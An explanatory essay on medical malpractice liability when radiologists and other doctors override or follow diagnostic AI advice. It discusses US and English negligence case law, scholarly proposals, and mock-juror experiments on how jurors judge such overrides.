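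With enough cases, a hospital can also test whether she follows right advice more often than wrong advice. The scoping review found that people usually do, to some extent. If she follows both equally often, her review adds no accuracy. Deferring may still be her best policy, but then the hospital shouldn't count her as a check on the AI.

In a single case, the best evidence is whether she could have seen a sign of trouble in the time available, and whether she looked for one. A heatmap that highlights the bones in a pneumonia case is such a sign. What she should have looked for also depends on her job. If the hospital has told her to read only the flagged scans, she isn't biased when she doesn't read the others. If it relies on her as an independent second reader, she has to search every scan as though she had no software results, even though nearly all the unflagged ones are normal.

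Two radiologists might each pass a scan that the AI has wrongly cleared. One searched it at her usual pace and missed a bleed so faint that half of her colleagues would have missed it unaided. The other glanced at it for four seconds. Their reports are identical, and both may sincerely remember a careful search. The hospital can tell who searched carefully only if its viewing software recorded what each of them did.

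## Judging a refusal to follow AI advice under negligence law

Suppose the patient in the brain-scan case sues the radiologist who dismissed the flag. He has to prove that she owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused his injury. A doctor owes her patients a duty of care, so the dispute is about breach and causation. She breached her duty if she fell below the standard of care. The breach caused his injury if he would have avoided it had she met that standard. To win, he has to persuade the court that each element is more likely than not.

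The software's flag mainly complicates the question of breach. The court must decide what an ordinarily skilled radiologist does when software contradicts her, but radiologists have had little time to settle on a practice.

### Custom and its limits

Courts often start with custom, meaning what most people in a trade do. Custom is evidence of reasonable care, but courts decide what care is required. The best-known case on the limits of custom is *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). In 1928 two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing along the Atlantic coast in a gale. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the storm warnings. Most tug companies did not supply radios, but the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit still held the owners negligent. Judge Learned Hand noted that a suitable radio was cheap, and wrote that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new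 and available devices".

Lawyers who expect a duty to use AI often cite this case. It helps less against a radiologist who used the software and disagreed with it. She is more like a captain who heard a forecast of a storm, saw a clear sky and sailed. Hand did not have to decide whether such a captain was negligent, and the answer would surely depend on how good the forecasts were and what the captain could see.

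American doctors long had more protection than tug owners because of two special rules, which Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau describe in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019). Doctors could defend themselves by showing that they had followed medical custom, and courts compared them only with doctors in similar communities. Both rules have weakened. Courts now usually hold specialists such as radiologists to a national standard, and by 2009 almost half the states judged doctors by reasonable care instead of medical custom.

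Even under the old rules, the standard could change quickly. In 1910 a Washington State court heard that doctors used X-rays only as a matter of extreme care, and held that failing to take one was not enough to decide a case without a jury. By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough to establish a case of negligence. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's highest court went further and held eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a cheap glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test people that young. Other courts did not follow that decision directly.

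Courts can also require a technology too soon. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of a baby's heartbeat during labour would halve deaths and brain damage. Later studies undermined this, but critics cited by Froomkin and colleagues say doctors kept losing lawsuits for using the monitors improperly or not at all. A court that treated early accuracy figures for AI as settled could make the same mistake.

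### Weighing the burden against the risk

Hand later proposed a formula for the comparison in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under this formula, someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

Suppose a follow-up scan costs $1,000, counting the patient's time and the radiation. A missed bleed does $50,000 of harm on average, since some bleeds heal without treatment and others kill. If one flag in ten is correct, the expected loss from ignoring a flag is $5,000 (10% of $50,000), so the radiologist should order the scan. But if she is the more accurate radiologist from the earlier example, her careful second look lowers the chance of a bleed to 0.6% and the expected loss to about $300, so she can reasonably sign off without the scan.

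These figures match the earlier assumption that a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless scan. If a missed bleed does $500,000 of harm, the expected loss at the same 0.6% chance is $3,000, and signing off becomes negligent. The result therefore depends on the figure chosen for L, and a jury that has just met a brain-damaged patient may choose a much higher one than a hospital would. The jury should use the average harm from bleeds like the one she might have missed, not the harm to this patient, because she could not have known how badly he would fare.

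The formula is not a legal test in England. Berz treats it as a way to make explicit what English judges already weigh: how likely and how serious the harm is, how burdensome the precaution would be, and how useful the defendant's activity is to society.

### The English tests

English courts give more weight to professional opinion. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy because the doctors had neither given him relaxant drugs nor held him down. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to do either. The court held that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what he did as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently.

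*Bolitho* (1997) added that the opinion must have a logical basis. A child in that case died after a failure to intubate him, but the doctor won because the court found the medical opinion supporting the decision reasonable. Judges have nevertheless used this requirement to reject medical opinion. According to Berz, they have been willing to find it indefensible not to refer a patient for an available diagnostic test when there was even a small chance of serious harm.

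Under these tests, the radiologist needs other competent radiologists to testify that they would have signed off, and their reasons have to hold up under questioning. "We always trust our own eyes" would be a weak reason if trials had shown that the software catches bleeds that radiologists miss.

*The Consequences of the AI Act and Proposed AI Liability Directive* (2024) objects that *Bolam* and *Bolitho* assume a doctor who decides alone. It suggests that once nearly every doctor relies on an AI, no responsible body of opinion may remain to support one who doesn't. That could happen, but *Bolam* has never required a majority. A minority of radiologists who can explain why they override certain AI flags would still count as a responsible body.

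### The prediction that law will require the better machine

Froomkin and colleagues expect the law to push doctors towards AI. They assume that a system has become measurably better than doctors at some kind of diagnosis, meaning that it raises significantly fewer false alarms without missing more disease, misses less disease without raising more false alarms, or improves on both. Many tools that beat doctors on overall accuracy would not meet this definition.

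They then argue that the usual obstacles to new medical technology hardly apply to diagnostic AI. A new operation needs training, a new scanner costs millions, and an implant may have hidden long-term risks. Diagnostic AI can run anywhere and send its results to any clinic, so the cost per patient should be low. Suppose the software costs $10 per scan and prevents one missed bleed in every thousand scans. If each missed bleed causes $50,000 in harm, the software prevents an average of $50 in harm per scan, and a hospital without it looks negligent under Hand's formula. In states that judge negligence by custom, hospitals would face this pressure later, once most specialists had adopted the tool.

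They think the standard of care may at first be a doctor working with the machine, because the two make different mistakes. If the machine alone becomes as good as the pair, using it alone would satisfy the standard, and a doctor who overrode it would be "taking a terrible malpractice risk". They want to change the law so that the standard of care requires meaningful human participation, partly because they fear a loss of human knowledge.

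Their argument for using AI is stronger than their argument for following it. They favor following the machine because it is more likely to be right, but they accept that a doctor may depart from its judgment if she can articulate good reasons. They also say that a doctor who believes the machine's diagnosis is wrong has a duty to step in. It is hard to see how she could do so safely if every override exposed her to a terrible risk. The two claims are compatible only if courts distinguish a well-founded belief that the machine is wrong from a mere preference for one's own reading, and courts can't do that from accuracy figures alone.

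### Judging people against the computer

Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, would go further and have courts compare the defendant with a computer instead of a reasonable person once automating the task is practical and safer. In his example, a driver travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a child who runs into the road 150 feet ahead. A jury today might excuse her if no reasonable driver could have stopped in time. Under Abbott's rule, she would be liable if a self-driving car would have stopped in 100 feet, even if only superhuman reactions made that possible.

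Abbott answers the charge of unfairness by arguing that negligence law already treats some people this way. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English court refused to lower the standard for a defendant of below-average intelligence, and slow reflexes generally do not excuse a driver today. Better computers would put all human drivers in that position. People could still drive, but they would have to pay for any accident that a computer would have avoided.

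Abbott considers a less radical rule, under which courts keep the reasonable person but expect that person to use the computer. The driver would then be at fault for driving at all. He rejects this rule because of cases like black ice. Suppose a self-driving car is ten times safer than people in general but only half as safe on ice, and a careful human driver skids on an icy patch. Under this rule she would be liable for not having used the car, although she was the safer driver on ice. If the court instead asked what the computer would have done on the ice, she would probably not be liable.

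Under Abbott's rule, the radiologist in the brain-scan case would be liable for missing the bleed, however carefully she looked again, because the software had flagged it. If the software had missed it too, she would probably not be liable. She would be liable for every override that turned out to be wrong and gain nothing from the overrides that spared patients a needless scan, so she would order a follow-up after every flag, even if nine in ten were false alarms.

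The rule also fits driving better than reading scans. A self-driving car brakes or doesn't, so a court can compare its action with the driver's. Software that reads scans produces a probability, such as a 10% chance of a bleed, and someone still has to decide what to do about it. Abbott exempts a defendant if no computer existed for the task, none was available to her, it was prohibitively expensive, or there was an overriding reason not to automate, such as a legal requirement for a human operator. The last exemption might cover most of medicine as long as the law requires a doctor to make the decision.

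### Berz's conditions for a duty to follow

Berz responds to the argument from accuracy by arguing that a duty to follow an AI needs institutional support as well as good statistics. She sets four conditions for such a duty.

1. **Lawful approval.** Britain and the EU require medical devices to carry a UKCA or CE mark, and an outside body has to review most diagnostic AI. Using an unapproved device could itself be negligent, so nobody can have a duty to follow its advice.
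2. **Endorsement.** A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, has recommended the tool for this purpose. An approval mark mainly concerns safety and technical compliance, while NICE also examines whether the tool works in practice and is worth its cost. A doctor can't be expected to do that research herself. If doctors generally come to accept a tool, professional custom may replace formal endorsement.
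3. **Fit to this patient.** The patient and the question lie within the tool's intended scope. Software validated only on adults creates no duty when the patient is a child.
4. **An output the doctor can interpret.** She doesn't have to understand the algorithm, but she must be able to see in clinical terms why it gave this answer. An outline around the suspected bleed might be enough.

When all four conditions hold, following the advice will usually count as reasonable. Rejecting it is not automatically negligent, but the doctor must explain why, and her reasons must concern the patient or a recognised limitation of the tool. Berz builds on *Price v Cwm Taf* (2019), where the court said that departing from established clinical guidance calls for an explanation. Unease alone does not justify rejecting an endorsed tool's output, just as it does not justify refusing to use the tool.

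Berz and Froomkin's group disagree mainly about the second condition, endorsement. Suppose trials show that cheap software halves the number of missed bleeds, but NICE needs two more years to review it. On Berz's account, doctors have no duty to follow it in the meantime, while the reasoning in *The T. J. Hooper* would allow a court to find that the profession has lagged. *Bolitho* would allow a similar finding, since it lets an English judge reject professional opinion that new evidence has made illogical. Endorsement is therefore probably better treated as strong evidence of what is reasonable than as a strict requirement. Still, the history of fetal monitors illustrates a good practical reason to wait for it.

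Berz limits her framework to systems that find patterns in medical data and leaves out generative models. A language model will explain its answer if a doctor asks. The explanation would seem to satisfy the fourth condition, but it may have little to do with how the model reached the answer.

### Whether an output must be interpretable

The fourth condition is the most open to challenge. When trials have shown that a drug works, doctors prescribe it even if nobody fully understands its mechanism. If an opaque program finds bleeds far more reliably than any radiologist, a radiologist who dismisses its warnings because she can't interpret them puts patients at risk of missed bleeds.

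Berz replies that drug approval gives doctors a kind of assurance that current AI approval does not. This is a good reason to be cautious and demand better trials, but the objection would no longer apply to a tool that passed them, even if the tool remained opaque. Berz also replies that a doctor is answerable for her decisions and must be able to give reasons for them. But "this tool is right nine times in ten for patients like you, and I found nothing to suggest that you are an exception" is a reason that the patient can understand.

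Explanations also help less than the condition implies. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps did not clearly protect clinicians from a biased model. A doctor required to follow an output because it came with a plausible heatmap is not much safer than one required to follow it because of the model's record.

A narrower requirement would be easier to defend, namely that the doctor have enough information to tell whether this patient might be an exception. She should know what data the software received, how it performs on similar patients, and whether this scan is unlike those used to train it. Berz includes some of this in her account of a good interface. A tool could provide all of this information even if it could not explain an individual result.

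Berz suggests that a doctor who relies on AI may have a duty to investigate further when the stakes are grave and the AI gives no visible reason for its output. The same should hold for a doctor who wants to reject the output. If the software flags a scan for a possible bleed without indicating where it might be, the radiologist has no duty to believe the flag, but she has more reason to search the whole image or ask a colleague.

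### Proving that the AI was better than this doctor

Berz demands proof that the AI's superiority was decisive for this patient and this doctor. As a rule about breach, this is hard to reconcile with the objective standard she describes, under which a court compares the defendant with an ordinarily skilled radiologist, whatever the defendant's own skill. To show breach, the patient should therefore have to compare the software with ordinarily skilled radiologists, and published studies can help him do that.

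The defendant's own record may still matter as part of her explanation. If she finds more bleeds than the software does, she had better reason than most to trust her second look. She and her hospital are also far more likely than the patient to have these figures.

Suppose a radiologist finds 80% of bleeds and the software finds 90%. Testing both on 100 confirmed bleeds would show a statistically significant difference, by the usual standard, only about half the time. A civil court needs less certainty than a scientific journal, so a smaller sample might persuade it. But her figures have to come from scans she read without AI, and she may stop reading scans that way once her hospital adopts the software. The comparison would remain possible if the hospital made radiologists record their own reading before seeing the software's.

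Berz's caution makes more sense for causation. Courts hesitate to infer from a group statistic what happened to one person. In *XYZ v Schering* (2002), a case about contraceptive pills and cardiovascular injury, the court considered whether showing that the pills had doubled the risk would be enough. But in an override case, the patient often has direct evidence. The software flagged his scan, the bleed was there, and a follow-up would probably have shown it. He still has to prove that earlier treatment would have prevented the damage, but that doesn't depend on whether the AI is better than the doctor.

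Proof is harder if the doctor never used the software, because someone has to establish what it would have found. A hospital that has kept the scan and the right version of the program can run the program on the scan. Froomkin's group warned that this would be difficult with a system that keeps learning from new data.

### Following a wrong output

A doctor who always followed the AI could also be negligent. Berz imagines a doctor who stops investigating because an AI has failed to flag a brain tumour. If NICE had endorsed the tool, relying on it would at first sight be reasonable. The doctor could still be negligent if she used it outside its intended scope, ignored a known weakness, or overlooked other evidence that contradicted it. If the tool's heatmap highlighted the wrong part of the image, she should have checked by other means. Froomkin and colleagues add that accepting a diagnosis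 that any reasonable doctor would recognise as absurd could be gross negligence.

The tool's purpose also matters. Berz separates software that improves diagnosis from software that speeds up the work, for example by sorting scans so that radiologists read the most urgent first. Relying on a sorting tool for a diagnosis is riskier, and a radiologist who misses a bleed is not excused because the tool placed the scan low in the queue.

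A radiologist can be liable for rejecting a correct output or for accepting a wrong one, but the risks are unequal. Accepting a false flag leads to a needless scan, which rarely results in a lawsuit, while accepting a false "clear" can result in a patient's death. Fear of liability will therefore push her to act on every flag, and she will still have to search the scans that the software has cleared.

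Doctors' organisations want to shift some of this risk. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws to protect doctors when AI products they used as intended injure patients. The association also wants hospitals and insurers that require a particular product to be responsible for its errors. The second demand makes good sense, since a hospital that chooses the software and tells doctors to follow it has taken over part of the decision. But a shield that covered only doctors who followed the AI would give doctors another reason not to override it.

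### What missing records can imply

The radiologist's explanation is weak evidence if only her memory supports it. Berz therefore wants doctors to record the AI's output and how they came to accept, modify or reject it. A one-line note can be enough: "Flag reviewed. Marked area is calcification, unchanged since last year's scan."

If records are missing, a court may draw an adverse inference, resolving some of the uncertainty against the party who should have kept them. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer had failed to make compulsory noise measurements, so the court viewed the employee's evidence more favourably and the employer's with scepticism. The court declined to draw the inference in *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), where the defendant could not produce a log of telephone calls but had no duty to keep one.

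Berz concludes that a court is most likely to draw an inference from a missing record when someone had a duty to keep it and that duty existed to protect people like the claimant. The burden of proof stays with the patient, who cannot simply argue that such an accident must have been somebody's fault, because even well-validated software makes mistakes.

The EU's AI Act will strengthen such arguments by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. Most malpractice claims take much longer than that. A hospital that deleted its logs after seven months might comply with the Act and still be unable to show whether the radiologist opened the flagged image. Hospitals would be wise to keep the logs for as long as they keep the scans.

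The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped claimants more directly by letting courts presume fault when a defendant failed to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. *The Consequences of the AI Act and Proposed AI Liability Directive* notes that it would not have covered cases in which a doctor decided how to use the AI's output in treating the patient. The EU has since withdrawn the proposal, so patients have to rely on national law.

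### The brain scan with two kinds of tool

Suppose first that the hospital is trying out software that regulators have approved but neither NICE nor any similar body has endorsed. Under Berz's conditions, the radiologist has no duty to follow the flag. But she did see it, and English courts take a defendant's actual knowledge into account. If a trainee had told her he thought he saw blood, she would have looked again, and a second look after a flag takes just as little time.

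If the radiologist looked again carefully and still saw nothing, she has a good defence, since other competent radiologists would probably have cleared the scan too. If she dismissed the AI's flag without looking, her decision would be hard to justify logically, and she probably breached her duty. The patient could still lose on causation. If the bleed was so faint that only 40% of competent radiologists would have seen it on a second look, he can't show that a second look would probably have saved him. He would have to argue that she should also have ordered a follow-up scan.

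Now suppose that NICE has endorsed the software for adults with head injuries, and the patient is an adult with a head injury. The software outlines the suspicious area. Under the guidance, radiologists should review every flag and order a follow-up scan unless they can account for what the software marked. All four conditions hold, so the radiologist must explain the refusal to the court.

An older scan showing the same bright spot would be a good answer. "These flags are usually wrong" would not, because NICE presumably knew the false-alarm rate when it wrote the guidance. The hardest answer to assess is "I looked again and saw no blood." It is more than unease because it rests on a skilled examination of the image, but it doesn't explain the marked area. It would probably fail under guidance this strict. It might succeed if the guidance left the decision to the reader and she was good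 at finding the faint bleeds that such flags tend to concern. If she found only half of them and one flag in ten was correct, the chance of a bleed would still be more than 5%. The expected loss in the earlier example would then be more than $2,500, compared with $1,000 for the scan.

Berz suggests that hospitals prepare for such disagreements, for instance by sending serious ones to a second doctor. A radiologist who had asked a colleague and recorded the answer would be much easier to defend, even if both had missed the bleed.

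### What courts have decided

No court is known to have ruled on whether a doctor was negligent for overriding a more accurate AI. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that experts see few established precedents on how AI changes malpractice liability in fields like radiology. In Britain, the law firm Kennedys sees no current duty to use AI in treating patients, but thinks the duty of care could broaden to include using it "or even defer[ring]" to it.

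The nearest case is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), although nobody in it had overridden an AI. A man died after being screened for heart abnormalities, and his widow sued the company behind the screening program, the clinic and two doctors. The Supreme Court of Alabama upheld part of the judgment in the defendants' favour and reversed part of it. According to Bettelheim, the software's developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts accept similar clauses, the doctor will be the obvious person to sue because she makes the final decision.

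The prediction by Froomkin's group therefore remains untested. The lack of judgments is weak evidence against it, because most claims settle, and hospitals and insurers may already be changing their practices to avoid lawsuits. Experiments with mock jurors give some idea of how a trial might go, but the judge, expert witnesses and the rules described above would also influence the result.

### Drivers, lawyers and other professions

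Most of this reasoning also applies outside medicine. *The T. J. Hooper* concerned tugs, and American courts have generally protected the customs of other trades less than those of doctors. The *Bolam* test compares anyone who exercises a special skill with ordinarily competent members of the same profession, so an English court could apply it to an architect or a solicitor.

Berz's conditions would work differently for lawyers. Suppose a lawyer reviews a contract, an AI warns that one clause is unenforceable, and she leaves it in. The legal profession has no close equivalent of NICE to test such tools and recommend them for particular tasks, so the endorsement condition would usually not be met. Accuracy is also harder to establish, because most contracts are never tested in court.

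The lawyer, however, can check the warning more easily than the radiologist can check a flag. If the AI cites a statute, she can read it. She may have no duty to accept the AI's conclusion, but she would struggle to justify ignoring a specific warning that ten minutes' reading would have confirmed. The same check would also keep her from relying on a case the AI had invented.

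## How mock jurors judge doctors who override an AI

Without court rulings to study, researchers have turned to mock jurors. Each participant reads a short invented case about a doctor and an AI, called a vignette, and judges the doctor. The researchers change one detail at a time, such as whether the AI found a bleed, to measure how much it affects the jurors' judgments.

### Accepting or rejecting treatment advice

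*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 US adults judged a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital routinely used an AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. In all four versions, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher ratings implying less risk of liability.

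Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with US adults in 2023 and extended it to Germany, a civil-law country without malpractice juries. German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide whether a doctor was at fault, so the researchers put the case to doctors at four German academic hospitals, and to ordinary German adults for comparison. The average ratings were as follows (the paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07).

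| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Large dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Large dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, American jurors rated a doctor 1.22 points higher when she followed the AI's advice, whichever dose she gave, and 0.68 points higher when she gave the standard dose. Agreeing with the AI therefore counted for more than following ordinary practice. A doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose lost both advantages. A doctor who rejected advice to give the large dose kept only the smaller one, so jurors rated her slightly lower than if she had accepted the advice.

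Among Americans, the incentive to accept AI advice shrank between 2020 and 2023, although Tobia and colleagues had predicted that it would grow as AI became more common. By 2023 the AI's support added only 0.42 points to jurors' ratings, and jurors rated accepting and rejecting the large dose about equally. Differences between the samples may explain some of the fall, since the researchers excluded about a third of the participants in 2020 and almost half of the Americans in 2023, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks.

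The German doctors were more lenient than the American adults, but they too gave their lowest rating to the doctor who used the large dose against the AI's advice. They rated the large dose as highly as the standard one if the AI had recommended it. Only 248 doctors took part, so the exact differences are uncertain. Still, a legal system that relies on experts wouldn't necessarily free doctors from the pressure to follow an AI.

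### A missed bleed or cancer

The dosage experiments didn't include a doctor without AI, so they can't show whether having an AI makes a doctor's position better or worse. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues added that comparison in a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They gave 652 adults a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed and 682 adults a case in which one missed a cancer. Participants decided whether the radiologist had met her duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient under each of five conditions:

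| Condition | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and jurors learned its false omission rate was 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and jurors learned its false discovery rate was 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Mock jurors sided against the radiologist more often when she overrode a correct AI flag than when she made the same mistake without AI, by about 17 percentage points in the bleed case and 13 in the cancer case. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50.0% sided against her, compared with 56.3% when there was no AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance. A radiologist who passes a scan because the AI did therefore can't count on the AI's agreement as a defence.

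Telling jurors the AI's error rates helped the radiologist more. A false omission rate of 1% means one in 100 scans the software clears contains the abnormality. A false discovery rate of 50% means half of its flags are wrong. Learning the false discovery rate lowered the share of jurors siding with the patient by 24 percentage points in the bleed case, but by less than 6 in the cancer case. Bernstein told AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that people may engage in "magical thinking about AI" and assume it is more accurate than it is. If so, jurors who heard the error rates were correcting an overestimate of the AI's accuracy.

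But the same figure could help the patient's lawyer. If half the flags are right, a flagged scan has a 50% chance of containing a bleed before the radiologist looks again. Even if she finds 95% of bleeds and correctly clears 95% of normal scans, a flagged scan that she clears on her second look still has a 5% chance of containing a bleed, well above the earlier 2% threshold for ordering a follow-up. The jurors seem to have considered how often the AI was wrong, but a careful radiologist would also consider the danger of ignoring a flag that might be right. An expert for either side could therefore change how jurors understood the figure.

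### Reading the scan once or twice

Bernstein's team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects her liability, in a 2026 study in *Nature Health*. They reused the brain-scan case with 282 adults. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the patient was 50 and had stroke symptoms. His doctors needed to rule out a bleed before giving him a clot-dissolving drug. The bleed was missed, and the drug made it worse.

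In one version the radiologist read the scan once, knowing that the AI had flagged it. In the other she read it without the AI, then read it again after seeing the flag. She reported no bleed each time. The patient won the support of 106 of the 142 people (74.7%) who judged the single reading, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) who judged the double reading. The double reading thus reduced her liability to about the level found without AI in the earlier experiment.

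The patient suffered the same injury in both versions, and the radiologist gave the same wrong answer. Jurors evidently gave the radiologist credit for how she reached that answer, as negligence law allows. But the experiment can't show whether they valued an independent first opinion or a second look, because the double reading provided both. A third version, in which she looked twice after seeing the AI's flag, would have separated the two.

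Bernstein told AJMC that practices face a trade-off, because double reading takes longer but reduces liability when the radiologist misses something.

### The liability of agreeing and disagreeing

Tobia and colleagues distinguish the chance that a patient is harmed from the chance that a jury will then hold the doctor liable. Multiplying the two shows when deferring to the AI would lower the doctor's expected liability.

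Suppose an AI recommends a treatment with a 10% chance of serious harm. The doctor knows something about the patient that the AI doesn't, and correctly estimates that another treatment has an 8% chance. Suppose also that jurors would treat her as they treated the radiologist in the bleed case, siding with a harmed patient 50% of the time if she had agreed with the AI and 73% of the time if she had overridden it. Her risk of an adverse judgment is then 5.0% if she follows the AI (10% × 50%) and 5.8% if she overrides it (8% × 73%). Deferring lowers her legal risk, although it would harm 20 more patients in every thousand.

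At these rates, an override has to reduce the chance of harm by almost a third before it reduces the doctor's liability. Telling jurors the AI's error rates does little to change this. With the bleed figures of 34% and 48.8%, her risk of being found liable would be 3.4% if she followed the AI and 3.9% if she overrode it. Disclosure lowers her risk either way, but following the AI keeps nearly the same relative advantage.

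A radiologist who disputes a flag faces a different problem. Agreeing with the flag protects her almost completely, because a patient whose follow-up scan is normal has little to sue over. In the earlier example, a careful second look left a 0.6% chance of a bleed, and signing off was the better decision because its expected loss was $300, while a follow-up cost $1,000.

Her own liability gives her the opposite incentive. Divya Kumari and colleagues found that payments in radiology malpractice cases since 2010 averaged $344,197, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*. If one missed bleed in ten led to a payment of that size, the expected payment from signing off would be about $200 (0.6% × 10% × $344,197). If she ordered the scan, the expected payment would be almost zero, and somebody else would pay the $1,000 for the scan. A radiologist who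 ordered a scan for each of 1,000 such flags would spend $1 million of other people's money to prevent $300,000 of harm.

Doctors had this incentive to order unnecessary tests long before AI. An AI flag strengthens it because a doctor who overrides the flag leaves a record of rejecting a warning, which jurors hold against her. *Explainability matters*, a 2025 paper, reaches a similar conclusion about the law, that following the AI is apparently the safer way for a doctor to minimise liability. Malpractice insurance reduces the financial risk, but a doctor who expects a lawsuit may still fear the time it takes and the damage to her reputation.

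#### Whether doctors respond to the incentive

There is a little direct evidence that they do. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, three of which included results from a sham AI. Before one of those three, the researchers said they would keep the AI's results in the patient's file, and before another they said they would delete them.

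Eight of the X-rays were of patients without cancer whom the sham AI flagged anyway. Radiologists recommended a follow-up for these patients 51.4% of the time without AI, 80.5% when they expected the results to be deleted and 86.0% when they expected them to be kept. The researchers suggest that agreeing feels safer when the AI's opinion is on record. Most of the increase came from the flag itself, though. The difference between keeping and deleting was only 5.5 points, or about two of the 40 readings of these X-rays by the five radiologists analyzed. But they faced no real lawsuits, and a real one might have more influence.

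Experience may also reduce the fear. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* evaluated software that prioritises chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service. Some radiologists were wary of disagreeing with the software at first but soon became comfortable overriding it. They pointed out that they could see the patient's history and earlier images, while the software analysed only one X-ray. Patients in the evaluation expected people to become less tolerant of errors as confidence in the software grew.

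### From a vignette to a verdict

Real juries side with patients much less often than these mock jurors did. *Emergency Department and Urgent Care Medical Malpractice Claims 2001–15* (Wong, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) examined 6,779 closed claims in the United States. Of these, 65.9% were dropped, withdrawn or dismissed, and 22.8% were settled. Another 515 (7.6%) went to trial, where juries found for the defendant in 477 cases (92.6%). The mock jurors' 73% therefore does not predict how often a radiologist would lose. The differences between conditions are more useful because they show which facts make jurors more or less sympathetic.

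Jurors' views matter even when claims settle, because lawyers negotiate with a possible verdict in mind. Of the claims Wong and colleagues studied in which a patient received money, 86% were settled. Failed claims can also be expensive. Defending a claim that was dropped, withdrawn or dismissed cost an average of $25,996, and winning at trial cost $111,446. If a rejected flag encourages more patients to sue, it can therefore add to defense costs even if few of them win.

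American judges can also rule for the doctor without a jury if no reasonable juror could find that she fell below the standard of care. This might protect the doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice, whatever jurors would have thought of her. It would help the radiologist less, since experts could easily disagree about whether an ordinarily skilled radiologist would have seen the bleed.

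#### Expert witnesses and deliberation

Online participants don't hear expert witnesses, and Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that competing testimony might change the result. An older experiment came closer to a real trial, though it tested a simple scoring aid for appendicitis instead of AI. For *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (2008), Arkes, Shaffer and Medow sent jury-eligible adults a DVD of a malpractice trial. The doctor's use of the aid made no difference to the verdict. But jurors who found the doctor liable wanted a harsher punishment if the doctor had defied the aid than if the doctor had followed it.

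The researchers' earlier conference abstract, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (2006), reports a stronger result. Its 655 jurors were more likely to find the doctor liable if he used the aid and ignored its indication of probable appendicitis. The 2008 abstract doesn't mention this effect. The filmed trial therefore supports the idea that jurors resent a doctor who rejects a warning, but it is weaker evidence that this resentment changes their verdict.

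Mock jurors also decide alone, while real jurors deliberate together. Diamond and Salerno, in *Empirical analysis of juries in tort cases*, conclude that juries usually weigh conflicting evidence sensibly, though their strategies sometimes mislead them. Discussion might expose a juror's exaggerated faith in AI, but it could also strengthen a common prejudice. Suppose twelve jurors start with independent views in the proportions found in the bleed case. A majority would initially favor the patient 92% of the time if the AI had found the bleed, and 56% of the time if there was no AI. If initial majorities tend to win, a 17-point gap in individual jurors' support for the patient would become a 36-point gap in jury verdicts.

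Real cases may also have other defendants, such as the hospital or the developer, who could take some of the blame, though it may not stay with them. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on accidents with generative AI outside medicine. In it, 36% of mock jurors blamed the AI itself, but this blame often moved to the user or the victim once jurors learned that an AI can't be legally at fault.

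#### The overrides that jurors never see

The patient was harmed in every AI malpractice vignette. This is realistic, because patients who do well rarely sue, but it hides the benefit of good overrides. A doctor who overrides an AI only when she has strong evidence may fare worse than her colleagues in each lawsuit and still face less liability overall, because she harms fewer patients. In the treatment example, overriding would have lowered her overall liability if it had cut the chance of harm from 10% to 5%.

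The brain-scan vignettes also leave out the evidence that would best justify overriding the AI. The radiologist reports that she sees no bleed, but she doesn't point to an older scan with the same bright spot or explain what the software mistook for blood. Jurors who punish her for disagreeing with the AI might accept her decision if she explained it. Researchers could test this by adding a one-line explanation to her report and changing nothing else in the case.

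## Workplace and professional rules on following or overriding the machine

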